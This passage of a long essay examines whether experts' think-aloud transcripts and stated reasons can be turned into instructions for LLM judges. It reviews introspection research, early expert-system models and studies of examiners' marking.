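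To see how reliable this was, two members of the team coded 50 recordings by hand and compared graphs by counting the changes needed to turn one into another. All seven LLMs agreed with the humans significantly less than the humans agreed with each other, although for the best models the two ranges overlapped a lot. Wurgaft and colleagues call the reliability moderate. The human coders needed over eight hours for 50 recordings, and at that rate all the recordings would have taken about 816 hours. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, coded the full set in under two hours for $74.

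The results on reactivity are reassuring. People who thought aloud solved 49% of the problems, compared with 53% for people who worked on the same problems silently, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.067). Thinking aloud clearly slowed people down, from 118 to 125 seconds per problem. Since every problem ended after three minutes, the slower pace may have kept them from solving a few. The same problems were hard for both groups. Their success rates on each problem correlated at 0.79, close to the 0.83 correlation between two random halves of the think-aloud group.

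The graphs also showed patterns that could not be seen in the answers alone. Players solved only 20% of the problems that required division, and in 47% of the failures they had never mentioned trying division. Players rarely worked backward, but they succeeded more often when they set one subgoal (65%) than when they set none (53%). A developer studying experts would hope to find similar steps that good performers take and others skip.

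The Game of 24 is an unusually good case, however, because every legal move is known in advance and a spoken phrase such as "five minus four" identifies the move exactly. Even so, the team had to assume that players search through possible states, and anything that didn't fit this assumption was left out of the record. For example, one player's remark, "There has to be some multiplication here," had no place in the graph. Nobody has a list of legal moves for rating arguments, so a larger share of what experts say would probably not fit either.

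### The sufficiency test

Two coders can read a transcript the same way even when it doesn't contain enough to account for the person's behavior. Simon and the computer scientist Allen Newell developed a test of whether a transcript contains enough, alongside their work on the General Problem Solver, an early program that drew on think-aloud data. The researcher writes a program that follows the steps in the protocol, runs it on the person's task, and compares its moves and answer with the person's. If they match, the protocol contained enough to produce the behavior. Ericsson and Simon describe the goal as process models "so explicit that they could actually produce the predicted behavior".

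The proposal for LLM judges is essentially this test with an LLM in place of the program. It has limits that apply to both.

Passing the test doesn't show that the person thought the way the program does. Ruth's 0.3 could come from multiplying a centrality of 0.6 by a strength of 0.5, or from subtracting 0.1 from a first impression of 0.4 because the complaint fits every alternative. Both programs give 0.3 for the lottery objection, but they give different scores for other objections, such as one that decisively refutes a minor claim and doesn't fit every alternative. The researcher therefore needs new cases chosen to tell the programs apart.

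A program may also succeed because of what the programmer added, since protocols have gaps that somebody has to fill before the program will run. In the 1960s the programmer at least had to notice each gap, because a program with a missing rule stops or does something absurd. If Ruth's instructions leave out how to recognize a complaint that fits every alternative, an LLM will fill the gap with whatever it learned in training, and the developer may never find out. An LLM that reproduces Ruth's ratings is therefore much weaker evidence about her transcript than a 1960s program would have been. The obvious control is to run the same LLM on the same cases without her steps and see how much worse it does.

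### Programs modeled on one expert

In an early test on professional judgment, published in 1962, Geoffrey Clarkson wrote a program from the spoken reasoning and past decisions of one bank trust investment officer, who chose stocks for other people's trust funds. Given the facts about a beneficiary, the program decided whether the account should aim for growth or income, worked through a list of suitable stocks, and divided the money among those that passed its tests. Clarkson ran it on four new accounts, and most of its picks matched the officer's. This is a strong result for the time, since choosing a portfolio involves many decisions that could go wrong. But four accounts from one officer are too few to estimate how often the program would fail.

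Benjamin Kleinmuntz did something similar in 1963 with the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a long true-or-false questionnaire that gives a profile of scores on several scales. An expert reader thought aloud while sorting 126 college students' profiles by how well adjusted the students seemed. Kleinmuntz turned the remarks into if-then rules about the scores, which a computer could apply to new students. He also had outside information about which students were in difficulty, so he could check whether the rules were right as well as whether they matched the expert. The method suited this material because the expert had only numbers to look at. A rule about numbers, unlike Ruth's "any way of handing out places," means the same thing to a computer as to the person who states it.

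By the 1980s, researchers were writing such programs for auditors, the accountants who check a company's financial statements. In 1986 Rayman Meservy, Andrew Bailey and Paul Johnson modeled how auditors evaluate internal controls, a company's own procedures for preventing errors and fraud. In *Toward a Representation of Auditor Knowledge* (1989), Denna counts Meservy's model among the efforts to understand how an auditor thinks rather than simply automate a task. Denna built two more models of this kind, one of which failed.

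The model that failed was of an expert who reviewed finished audits. Its outline looks much like a modern judge pipeline. The first questions were whether a figure in the accounts looked troublesome, what might have caused the problem, and whether that cause existed. The next were whether there was enough justification for the figure, whether its presentation followed the applicable standards, and how it affected the review as a whole. Denna couldn't break the expert's complex reasoning down into elementary steps that a computer could carry out. Denna's lessons from the attempt include how fast the expert reasoned, how little documentation there was, and how individual the review process is. The speed fits Ericsson and Simon's account of practiced skill. A developer can apparently get a sensible list of questions from an expert without learning how she answers them.

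The model that worked was of an expert planning an audit, who had to estimate how likely it was that a part of the accounts contained a material error (one large enough to matter). The steps were few:

1. Assess how the client's overall risk has changed.
2. Compare the figures with what one would expect.
3. Assess the risk inherent in the particular part of the accounts.
4. Assess the risk that the client's controls would miss an error.
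5. Combine these into a likelihood of material error.

Most of the work went into describing the business that the program's steps referred to. The description had to cover how the client ordered, stored, shipped, displayed and sold its goods, who was responsible for what, and how a change in one part of the business would show up in the accounts. An auditor who says "that seems high for them" is using all of this without mentioning it. An LLM would supply a good deal of general business knowledge for the same steps, but somebody would have to give it the facts about this client.

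Denna evaluated the planning model by having it assess two areas of one real client's accounts, explain its knowledge of the client, and reason about two events that neither the client nor the auditor had encountered before, one of them a truckers' strike. Including unfamiliar events was a good idea, because a program that had only stored the expert's past conclusions would have no answer for them. But the evaluation is weak evidence of accuracy, because a program that was right half the time would pass two independent yes-or-no tests one time in four.

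### One expert or several

Researchers worked with single experts partly on principle. Denna quotes Simon's view that different experts may use quite different strategies for the same task, in which case a program that blends several of them may not describe anybody. Denna also argues, on practical grounds, that researchers must work with one expert at a time until they have a reliable way to settle conflicts between two recognized experts.

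A program built from one expert's knowledge also copies her biases, and comparing it with her own verdicts won't reveal them. In *Validation of Expert Systems* (1987), which discusses accounting programs, O'Leary recommended comparing the program both with the expert whose knowledge went into it, to check that it captured that knowledge, and with experts from the same school of thought who have no stake in it. He advised against using experts from a rival school for the second comparison, because they may disagree with the program for reasons unrelated to how well it was made. The developer should also include enough test cases and make them as varied as the problems the program will be used on.

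O'Leary's advice applies almost unchanged to LLM judges, and the part about testing is now easier to follow. Early researchers needed months to write a program for one expert, which left little time to test it. An LLM can run a pipeline on a thousand objections in an afternoon, and a developer can write a second pipeline from another expert's transcript for little more than the cost of recording it. People like Ruth still have to supply the verdicts used to test the pipelines, and each verdict takes perhaps ten minutes.

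## When people misreport the reasons for their judgments

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) made the best-known case against trusting people's explanations of their own judgments. They argued that people often can't say accurately how a particular influence affected a judgment or choice. When asked, people may rely on a theory about what usually causes that kind of judgment instead of recalling what they thought. If they then name the right cause, it's because the theory happens to fit.

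Nisbett and Wilson give the example of a guest who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. They suspect he asked himself why people in general enjoy parties, then quickly checked that his six worst enemies hadn't come.

Nisbett and Wilson's claim is narrower than people often assume. They accept that a person knows what she is attending to, feeling and intending, and that she can often report intermediate results of her thinking. They doubt that she can observe the process that turns all this into a judgment. Ruth can know that she thought about rich families while rating the lottery objection and that she settled on 0.3. But when she says whether that thought lowered the rating, she may be relying only on a theory about what makes arguments good.

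### Stockings, a novel and a job applicant

Nisbett and Wilson showed 52 shoppers four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked which was the best quality. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the interviewer asked about position directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

In another study, closer to grading, Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students got a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. The average ratings of emotional impact with and without the description differed by less than 0.1 on a seven-point scale. Yet 86% of the students who had read the description said it had increased the impact. Ruth could make the same mistake about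 a vivid example in an objection.

People can also get cause and effect backward. In one experiment, students watched an interview with a college teacher who had a European accent and acted either warm or cold. Most who saw the cold version found his accent, appearance and mannerisms irritating, and said these traits had made them like him less. But the traits were essentially the same in the warm version, where most students found them attractive, so the dislike had evidently come first. An examiner who scores an essay on several criteria could make the same mistake if she based the scores on a general impression and then cited them as her reasons for it.

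In the most ambitious study, by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, women read a long file on someone applying to work as a counselor at a crisis center. The researchers independently varied five details: whether the file described the applicant as attractive, whether it praised her academic record, whether it said she had spilled coffee during the interview, whether it mentioned a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Each reader gave the applicant four ratings and said how the details had affected each one. The researchers measured the actual effects by comparing average ratings with and without each detail. Observers who never saw the file guessed how such details would affect their own judgments.

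| Judgment | Correlation of readers' reports with actual effects | Correlation of readers' reports with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Readers correctly reported what had affected their ratings of intelligence, but so did the observers, whose guesses correlated with the actual effects at 0.98. For the other judgments, both groups were wrong in much the same way. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were applying the same theories, and that the theory about intelligence happened to be accurate. They proposed that a correct report should count as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess.

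An LLM is a well-informed observer because its training data include a great deal of writing about what makes arguments good. If Ruth's stated reasons predict her ratings no better than reasons the LLM guesses for her, her reasons might still be useful in a pipeline, as the intelligence result suggests, but the developer didn't need to interview her to get them.

### The replies

Smith and Miller replied in 1978 that the claim was unfalsifiable as stated and that some of the statistical tests were inappropriate. They reanalyzed the job applicant study and found clear evidence that readers did have access to their mental processes.

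The table gives some reason for doubt even without a reanalysis. Each correlation compares averages for only five details, so a correlation of 0.14 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.85 to 0.91. The study therefore can't establish that readers' accuracy was zero. Averaging also hides differences between individuals. If the women who said the spilled coffee had put them off liked the applicant less than the women who said it hadn't, that would be some evidence of self-knowledge, but these correlations would miss it.

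Smith and Miller also objected that Nisbett and Wilson define causes in a way that makes them impossible for participants to observe. In most of these experiments, each person sees one version of the material, and the effect is a difference between groups. A woman who read about the coffee never learned how she would have rated the applicant without it. Nihm made the same complaint satirically in *Self-reports on mental processes*, recommending such designs, with added deception, to anyone who wants to "prove" that people lack insight into themselves.

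*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) attributes these results to demand characteristics, the cues in an experiment that suggest what answer the researcher wants. A student asked "How did this passage affect you?" may assume that it had some effect. Nisbett and Wilson had conceded that this could have contributed to the result with the novel, and that some shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. The paper also rejects the comparison with observers, because a subject who remembers and an observer who guesses well can give the same answer. That could explain the results for intelligence, but it doesn't explain why readers and observers would make the same mistakes about liking.

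Ericsson and Simon object that the experimenters asked for causes afterward instead of thoughts during the task. This is a good defense of thinking aloud. A shopper who says "this one feels smoother" while handling the stockings is reporting a thought and makes no claim about what caused her choice. Her transcript can therefore be accurate, but it still won't mention the stockings' position. A developer who worked from it would tell the LLM to prefer smoother stockings, which wouldn't help it choose between identical pairs. Ericsson and Simon's objection supports the premise that reports reflect the expert's thoughts, but the premise that reports contain enough information for the LLM remains doubtful.

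The finding that holds up best against these objections is that people overlook influences they weren't attending to or would find absurd, and give a plausible reason anyway. In the stocking study, shoppers volunteered other reasons for preferring one of four identical pairs. Fear of looking foolish can't explain why they did so, and the result doesn't depend on a correlation over five points. These experiments don't establish the broader claim that people have no access to their reasoning. Smith and Miller suggested studying when people have access, and the better recent work does this.

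### Reasons for choices people didn't make

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked why they chose it. On a few trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the face they had rejected. Participants noticed only about a quarter of these swaps. When they didn't notice, they explained a choice they hadn't made, so their explanations had to be wrong. Some praised details, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had. Johansson and colleagues called the effect choice blindness.

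In 2012, Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg got a similar result with moral opinions, which matter more to people than a choice between two strangers' faces and which they may be more likely to remember. Their trick survey form reversed some of the statements participants had just rated. 69% of participants missed at least one of two reversals, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had originally said.

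These studies show that a fluent, specific explanation is weak evidence of a person's actual reasons, because people can produce one without any matching thought. They don't show that people make up the reasons for their real choices. Someone holding the photograph they chose may well remember why they chose it, whereas someone holding the wrong one has no true reason to give. Vogel, who studies how people keep track of their own choices, writes that researchers know very little about the mechanisms, whether or not people notice a swap.

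An ordinary clerical error can lead someone to misreport her reasons. If a spreadsheet lists Ruth's rating of an objection as 0.7 instead of 0.3 and an interviewer asks her a week later why she liked it, she may notice the error, or she may give plausible reasons for a rating she never gave. The developer would then put those reasons into the LLM's instructions. The interviewer should therefore show Ruth the objection again and ask her to confirm her rating before she explains it.

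### When explaining changes the verdict

Wilson and Jonathan Schooler showed in 1991 that asking people for their reasons before they judge can also change the judgment. They had 49 students taste five strawberry jams that trained tasters had already ranked for the magazine *Consumer Reports*. Students who simply rated the jams agreed fairly well with the trained tasters, with an average correlation of about 0.55. The correlation was only about 0.11 for students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam.

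Wilson and Schooler's explanation is that some qualities are easier to put into words than others. A student can easily write that a jam is lumpy, even if lumpiness had little to do with how much she liked it. She then adjusts her rating to fit what she wrote.

Many projects ask experts for a verdict and a justification together. If experts react as the students did, their ratings will be worse than usual, and their reasons will match the worse ratings. An automated judge built from both could do very well in testing and still disagree with the verdicts the experts would have given if they hadn't been asked to justify them.

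The effect should be smaller in experts. The students had probably never had to describe jam before, while a professional taster has a vocabulary for it and long practice at connecting the words to the taste. In 1989 Wilson, Dolores Kraft and Dana Dunn found that explaining an attitude disrupted it only in people who knew little about its object. Experts in moral philosophy should therefore be less likely than the students to change a rating when asked to explain it.

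The material being judged also matters. An argument already consists of statements, so an expert can name most of the features that make it good. In the studies that Fox, Ericsson and Best pooled, people who explained their thinking did better on tasks with right answers. Rating the logic of an objection seems closer to those tasks, while rating the style of a short story may be closer to tasting jam. A developer working with stories should collect the expert's verdict before asking for an explanation, and keep that verdict even if the expert then wants to change it.

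### Stated weights and inferred weights

A different line of research asks how much each feature counts in a person's judgments and whether she knows it. Suppose somebody else has scored a hundred objections for centrality (c), strength (s) and clarity (q), all on the same scale and with about the same spread. Ruth rates the objections, and a researcher fits an equation to her ratings:

$\hat{y} = b_0 + b_1c + b_2s + b_3q$

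Here ŷ is the predicted rating, and the coefficients $b_1$ to $b_3$ show how much the rating rises with each feature. If they are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, clarity has a quarter of the total weight. Ruth might say it counts for a tenth. The difference between her stated weights and the inferred ones measures how well she knows her own policy. Someone else has to score the features because Ruth's general impression might affect her scores for clarity, just as the students' general impression of the teacher affected their view of the teacher's accent.

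Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed such studies in 1971 in *Comparison of Bayesian and regression approaches to the study of information processing*. According to Nisbett and Wilson, most of the studies relevant to self-knowledge used clinical psychologists, who diagnosed patients from questionnaire scores, or stockbrokers, who judged companies from financial figures. Slovic and Lichtenstein concluded that self-insight was poor, and that every study that allowed the comparison had found "serious discrepancies" between the weights people stated and the weights inferred from their judgments.

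Nisbett and Wilson found it more striking that almost all the studies showed at least some agreement between the weights experts reported and the weights inferred from their judgments, since this was nearly the only evidence they could find of people reporting influences accurately. They attributed the agreement to training. Clinicians learn which scores indicate which disorders, so they could probably have stated their weights before seeing any patients. To separate self-knowledge from textbook knowledge, Nisbett and Wilson suggested also asking each expert to describe a colleague's weights. If a stockbroker's account of a colleague's weights predicts his own choices as well as his account of his own weights does, the result shows only that he knows the rules of his profession.

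The equation itself can also be wrong. Slovic (1968), in *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, had two stockbrokers rate the growth potential of stocks from 11 factors and found that both combined the factors configurally, meaning that the importance of one factor depended on the values of others. For example, strong earnings might matter a lot only when debt is low. No single weight for earnings would then be correct, so a broker who states one will seem to lack insight whatever number he picks. Ruth would have the same problem if she multiplied strength by centrality.

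Cash and Oppenheimer (2024) tried to improve the method in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*. They argue that the older studies often required more than a hundred judgments, which may have tired people and led them to decide by one feature. In their first study, people made only 14 choices, each among three houses described by six features. The researchers estimated each person's weights with a more flexible model, which could represent a preference for a house that is neither too small nor too large. Participants also divided 100% among the features to show how much each had counted. Of the 272 people who completed the task, 239 repeated it a day or two later, and Cash and Oppenheimer report that the measures were reliable. In a later study, people who knew their weights more accurately were happier with their choices.

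### Better access than psychologists expected

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, found much more self-knowledge than Slovic and Lichtenstein had. Participants made 100 choices between two rental homes or two movies, each described by nine features in a table. They then reported how much each feature had counted and which of several shortcuts they had used, such as using only one feature or weighting every feature they considered equally. The team fitted models that allowed for these shortcuts and found that only 40% of people seemed to use the full weighted sum that the older studies assumed everyone used.

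The team also paid observers to study another person's choices and work out how that person had made them. The observers' correlations here follow from the gaps that Morris and colleagues report:

| | Homes, same choices for all | Homes, new choices for each person | Movies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated and inferred weights, everyone | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Same, without people who used one feature | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
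| Observers' estimates and inferred weights | about 0.63 | not tested | about 0.32 |
| People who identified their whole method | 35% | 36% | 47% |

About half the people choosing homes used a single feature, as Cash and Oppenheimer would have predicted for such a long task. A single feature is easy to report, but the correlations barely fall when those people are left out. The comparison with observers is also tougher than in the job applicant study, because these observers saw every choice and earned more for accurate answers. The people who made the choices still did better, which suggests that they knew something about their reasoning that their choices didn't reveal.

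Decision scientists hadn't expected this result. When Morris and colleagues described the home study to 147 of them, they predicted an average correlation of 0.44 between stated and inferred weights, and only three predicted 0.80 or higher.

People were much worse at reporting how they combined the features. More than half misidentified their method, although a random guess would have been right only about one time in six. For someone building a judge, this suggests asking Ruth which features matter and roughly how much, but testing several combination rules against her ratings rather than relying on the one she describes.

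The results are compatible with the stocking study because the tasks differ in what people could fail to notice. Morris and colleagues listed every relevant feature in a table, told people at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, and later asked about the same nine features, which didn't include position on the screen. The stocking shoppers had no list, and wouldn't have thought to include what actually influenced them. People may know quite well how they weigh the features they look at without knowing that features they ignore also influence them.

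Grading an essay falls somewhere between the two. A rubric directs the examiner's attention to a few named qualities, as the table did. But the essay also has handwriting, a length, a tone and a place in the grading order, and she has to decide what counts as a good argument before she can weigh it. Morris and colleagues say that people may have less access to what influenced them when nobody lays out the features explicitly.

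### When to trust a stated reason

Nisbett and Wilson expected people to identify the reasons for their judgments correctly when the real influence was noticeable and plausible and there were few other plausible causes. They expected errors when the influence was the order in which things appeared, contrast with the previous item, or something that failed to happen. Graders can easily overlook the influence of an omission. A grader may give an objection a low score because it never considers the obvious reply, and then blame a clumsy sentence that she can point to.

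Unprompted remarks during a rating are still the best evidence, especially when they concern something in the text that Ruth was clearly considering. Her confidence adds little, since Morris and colleagues found that how much insight people felt they had into themselves didn't reliably predict how accurate they were. Experience with choosing homes or movies didn't reliably predict accuracy either, although such experience is very different from professional training.

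Experiments that vary the work being judged provide a stronger check. If Ruth says she marked the lottery objection down because it applies to every way of allocating places, a developer can write pairs of objections that differ only in whether the complaint applies to every alternative, and have her rate the two versions months apart, mixed in with many others. Her reason passes the check if she rates the version that applies to every alternative lower. The developer can also vary things she would never mention, such as whether the prose sounds like a chatbot's or whether the objection follows a very good one. If those changes affect her ratings, interviews about the content of arguments can't fully explain how she rates.

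To check whether interviewing Ruth added anything, the developer can ask a colleague of hers to read the same objections and her ratings, then write down what seems to have driven them. The developer then tests how well each set of reasons predicts Ruth's ratings of objections that neither person has seen. If Ruth's reasons predict them better, she has probably contributed something that an outsider couldn't infer. If both sets do equally well, the reasons may still be good instructions for an LLM, but the next set could come from someone whose time costs less.

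## What examiners say while they mark

Marking exams is much closer to grading an argument than choosing a home or a pair of stockings is. Like Ruth, examiners read somebody's work, apply a written standard and give a score. Researchers have recorded examiners thinking aloud since the 1980s, often while they score essays by people learning English.

### Recording examiners

In a typical study, examiners mark some scripts (candidates' written answers) in silence to get used to the scale, then mark others while thinking aloud. The researchers transcribe and code the recordings. They can then compare what examiners say about high-scoring and low-scoring essays, or check whether examiners mark differently when they think aloud. Wolfe (2005) compared examiners with one another in *Uncovering Rater's Cognitive Processing and Focus Using Think-Aloud Protocols*. He sorted 36 essay raters into three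 groups by how well their scores agreed with other raters' scores, recorded them all thinking aloud about the same 24 essays, and looked for differences in how the groups reached their decisions.

A developer who wants a detailed list of what raters talk about could start with Cumming, Kantor and Powers (2001), *Scoring TOEFL Essays and TOEFL 2000 Prototype Writing Tasks*. They recorded ten people who had taught English as a second or foreign language, each rating 60 essays from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and seven American specialists in English composition, each rating 40. The raters were told to score from 1 to 6 but were given no scoring criteria, so they had to use their own. The team sorted the remarks into 35 kinds of behavior, such as summarizing the writer's ideas, classifying errors and comparing the essay with others.

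In both groups, about 40% of these behaviors concerned understanding the essay and 60% concerned judging it, but the groups differed in what they attended to. Among the language teachers, 36% of the behaviors concerned language and 20% concerned ideas and organization. Among the composition specialists, the figures were 28% and 34%. An AI judge based on recordings of only one group would probably differ noticeably from one based on the other.

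Cumming and colleagues didn't test whether the remarks predicted the scores. The language teachers were also researchers on the project and had read an earlier study of this kind before they started, so they may have had some idea of what to say. Even so, the team describes the reports as "often just glimpses of the criteria people actually used".

### Impression first, wording second

In *Assessment criteria in a large-scale writing test*, Lumley (2002) studied an English test that the Australian government used in immigration decisions. He picked four reliable raters from a pool of 65. Each marked 24 texts in silence and another 24 while thinking aloud, scoring each text from 0 to 5 on task fulfillment, presentation (including spelling and punctuation), cohesion and organization, and grammar. In the think-aloud session, the correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.71 to 0.91.

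The raters seemed to follow the scale closely. They read the text, scored the four categories in turn, and sometimes looked back over the scores. Lumley counts 89% of their 3,747 comments during scoring as related to features in the scale. That figure is slightly high because, for task fulfillment, it includes 73 comments that only named the category or concerned the reading itself. Without them, the share for task fulfillment falls from 90% to 81%. Still, a developer who saw only these totals might conclude that the scale described the raters' thinking well.

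The individual transcripts are less encouraging. One rater read a short answer that did what the task asked. The description of a 4 for task fulfillment seemed to fit, and she said, "I don't know why I wouldn't give it a four." But the length bothered her, and the scale didn't mention length. She considered taking a mark off for cohesion, then took one off for presentation because of "a couple of spelling errors". Her final scores were 4, 3, 4 and 3. Lumley thinks the spelling errors look like a feeble pretext, which seems right.

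Another task asked candidates to describe a house they would like to win in a competition, and some explained why they deserved to win it. One rater gave two such answers a 1 each for task fulfillment. Another gave them a 2 and a 3, after asking herself what she had given "the other guy". A third didn't mention relevance, and the fourth objected to only one answer. All four had received training that covered relevance and notes meant to encourage tolerance.

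Lumley concludes that the rater forms "a uniquely complex impression independently of the scale wordings" and then uses the scale to justify her scores. In Wolfe's model of rating, raters also decide on a score first and then explain it by matching features of the essay to the criteria.

Lumley chose texts whose earlier scores a statistical model had flagged as surprising, to see the raters deal with problems. His examples show that an impression can override the scale, but not how often this happens in ordinary marking. An experienced rater's first impression may also depend heavily on the scale, since she has spent years learning to see essays in its terms.

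Raters don't all work in the same order, either. DeRemer (1998), in *Writing Assessment*, analyzed 360 scoring decisions by three highly experienced raters. They sometimes searched the scale for wording that fit their response to the text, sometimes scored straight from a quick general impression, and sometimes analyzed the criteria before settling on a score. They could approach the same text in different ways. DeRemer also cites Wolfe and Michael Ranney's finding that raters who agreed well with others tended to read the whole text before evaluating it, while less proficient raters kept stopping to evaluate parts of it. Most of the American specialists in Cumming's study also read the text quickly and then judged it.

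A rival account is that examiners score mainly by comparison. Davis (2014) describes a view from psychophysics (the study of how people perceive quantities) and behavioral economics that people judge how large or good something is by comparing it with other examples around them or in memory. Lumley's rater did this when she asked about "the other guy". If so, a score depends partly on essays the examiner has already read. An LLM given only one essay and a list of criteria doesn't have those essays for comparison, though a developer could put some graded essays in its prompt.

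### Judgments that leave few words

Irenka Suto and Jackie Greatorex studied the marking of GCSEs, the exams that pupils in England and Wales usually take at about 16. In *A cognitive psychological exploration of the GCSE marking process* (2006), they describe recording six mathematics examiners and six business studies examiners. Each examiner marked three batches of scripts in silence, then thought aloud over a fourth batch of five. In *What goes through an examiner's mind?* (2008), their fuller account of the study, they explain that they coded the marking of every answer to every part of a question. They found five strategies:

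| Strategy | What the examiner does | What one examiner said |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | Compares a short answer with the one in the mark scheme | "61.49 instead of sixty-nine pounds seventy, so no marks there" |
| Scanning | Looks through the answer for a particular detail | "I can see a four sixty-eight. Whoopee!" |
| Evaluating | Considers whether the answer is correct, using her own knowledge as well as the mark scheme | "His algebra is fine" |
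| Scrutinizing | Tries to work out what the candidate was doing when an answer is unexpected | "Now unusually, this candidate is suggesting, er, Miss Singh…as a decision-maker" |
| No response | Checks that the candidate really wrote nothing | "Blank: nothing" |

Suto and Greatorex interpret these strategies using dual-process theories, which distinguish fast, associative thinking from slow, rule-based thinking. They class matching as fast, and evaluating and scrutinizing as a mixture. Fast judgments are hard to put into words, as Ericsson and Simon would expect.

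What examiners leave unsaid matters more for some marking strategies than for others. When an examiner matches a number with the mark scheme, she may say almost nothing, but a developer can read the rule in the mark scheme. A remark like "His algebra is fine" is a bigger problem, because the examiner may have checked several lines of working and decided that a small slip didn't matter, but the transcript contains only her conclusion. Examiners talk more when they scrutinize an answer, so transcripts tend to contain a lot about strange answers and little about how examiners recognize an ordinary good one.

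Suto and Greatorex suggest that some judgments start out slow and become fast as an examiner gains experience or confidence. The examiners they interviewed agreed, and several worried that some colleagues switched to fast marking too soon. The study didn't follow anyone over time, so it can't confirm this. If it's true, the experts whose judgment a developer most wants to copy may have the least to say about how they reach it.

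Cumming's recordings offer mixed evidence on this. Among the language teachers, the more experienced raters tended to say more. The composition specialists, who had even more experience, produced roughly three-quarters as many pages of transcript per essay as the language teachers. But the specialists received a fixed fee, while the language teachers were paid by the hour.

### Does thinking aloud change the marks?

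Veridicality is how closely a report matches the thinking that took place. Khaled Barkaoui tested veridicality and reactivity in a 2011 study of essay rating, which a seminar handout from the University of Tsukuba (2012) summarizes. The 25 raters who thought aloud were 11 novices and 14 experienced teachers. Each rated 12 essays in silence and 12 others while thinking aloud, using a scale with a single overall score, and did the same using a scale with five separate scores.

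Raters who were harsh when they marked in silence were mostly still harsh when they thought aloud. Barkaoui estimated each rater's severity in both conditions, and the two sets of estimates correlated at 0.83. But when he checked whether individual raters had become harsher or more lenient than expected in either condition, 10 of the 50 possible results were statistically significant, whereas chance alone would produce two or three at the usual threshold. Thinking aloud therefore seems to have shifted some raters' scores while leaving most roughly unchanged. The average effect across many studies is close to zero, but a developer can't use it to determine whether thinking aloud shifted the scores of the particular rater she recorded.

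The design allows another explanation. The silent ratings always came first, and the raters marked different essays in the two conditions. Some raters may have changed because they were tired, had become used to an unfamiliar scale, or reacted unusually to particular essays.

Nineteen of the 25 raters said that thinking aloud hadn't affected their scores, but they may have been wrong, as the stocking shoppers were when they denied that position had affected their choice. Other comments suggest how talking could change a rating. Six raters said hearing their own voice made them second-guess themselves, five said they explained or justified their ratings more, and seven seemed to be aware of an audience. An expert who knows that her recording will be turned into instructions for an AI evaluator might well feel that she has an audience too.

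Barkaoui had less evidence on veridicality, because nobody had an independent record of the raters' thoughts. Six of the experienced raters (43%) and three of the novices (27%) said they hadn't been able to voice everything, but that difference is too small to mean much in a group of this size. The true number of raters with incomplete reports is probably higher, because a rater can't report leaving out something she never noticed. In *What do GCSE examiners think of thinking aloud?* (2006), Suto and Greatorex report that the GCSE examiners' views on the method's validity also varied considerably.

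### Putting the criteria first

If an examiner forms an overall impression and then finds criteria to support it, a judge pipeline that scores the criteria first reverses her order. The pipeline also applies a fixed set of criteria, whereas Vaughan wrote in 1991 that raters "do not, like computers, internalize a predetermined grid" (quoted in Erdosy, 2001).

Working from the transcript of Lumley's rater marking the short answer, a developer might instruct an LLM to take a mark off presentation for two spelling errors. The LLM would then penalize long answers with two errors but not short answers with none, even though the rater was bothered by the answer's shortness.

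Testing the combination rule on the examiner's own scores might not reveal the problem. If she adjusts her category scores to fit her overall impression, their sum will closely match her verdict, but the rule may still fail when an LLM scores the categories without knowing that impression. Emery Cooper's rating of the critique of approval voting, for example, almost exactly matched centrality times strength. Cooper may have followed the rubric, or may have felt that the critique deserved about a third and chosen scores to match.

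A developer could test whether scoring the criteria changes an expert's mind by asking her for one rating right after her first reading and another after she has scored them. If the two ratings are nearly always the same, the criteria probably have little effect on her judgment. But people like to be consistent, so giving the early rating may itself make her less likely to change it later.

But a justification can predict a verdict without having caused it. For example, if candidates who write very little also tend to spell badly, counting spelling errors will help predict the marks of an examiner who cares only about length.

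Whether the reply works depends on how the examiner picks her justifications. Suppose she marks down 40 essays out of 100 because they are short. Half of the short essays and half of the long ones contain spelling errors, but she mentions spelling only when she wants a reason to lower a mark. She therefore mentions it for 20 short essays and ignores it in 30 long ones. In her transcripts, every mention of spelling goes with a lower mark. But an LLM that marks down every essay with spelling errors will mark down 50, and the examiner will have marked down only 20 of those, or 40%, which is what the LLM would get on average by picking essays at random.

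Now suppose that 30 of the 40 short essays have spelling errors and only 15 of the 60 long ones do. The same rule picks out 45 essays, and the examiner marked down 30 of them, or 67%. Her justification is useful in this case, even though she still cares only about length.

The transcripts alone can't distinguish these cases, because they record when the examiner mentioned spelling but not how often she passed over it. The developer needs a person or an LLM to look for spelling errors in a new set of essays without seeing the marks, and then has to check whether the errors predict the marks. The result may not last. If the next year's candidates have a spell-checker, the errors will disappear and the LLM evaluator will stop marking down short essays, while the examiner will continue to do so.

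## What experts leave out and how interviews recover it

Experts leave out a lot when they describe their work. For example, an examiner who says "His algebra is fine" hasn't explained how to check algebra. An interviewer can recover some of what is missing, depending on why the expert left it out.

### Kinds of tacit knowledge

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". His example was a familiar face, which people can pick out of a huge crowd without being able to say how. He added that the police had found a way to get some of this knowledge from witnesses, by having them choose from a large collection of pictures of noses, mouths and other features. A witness who can't describe a nose may still recognize the right one, so what people can tell depends partly on how someone asks them.

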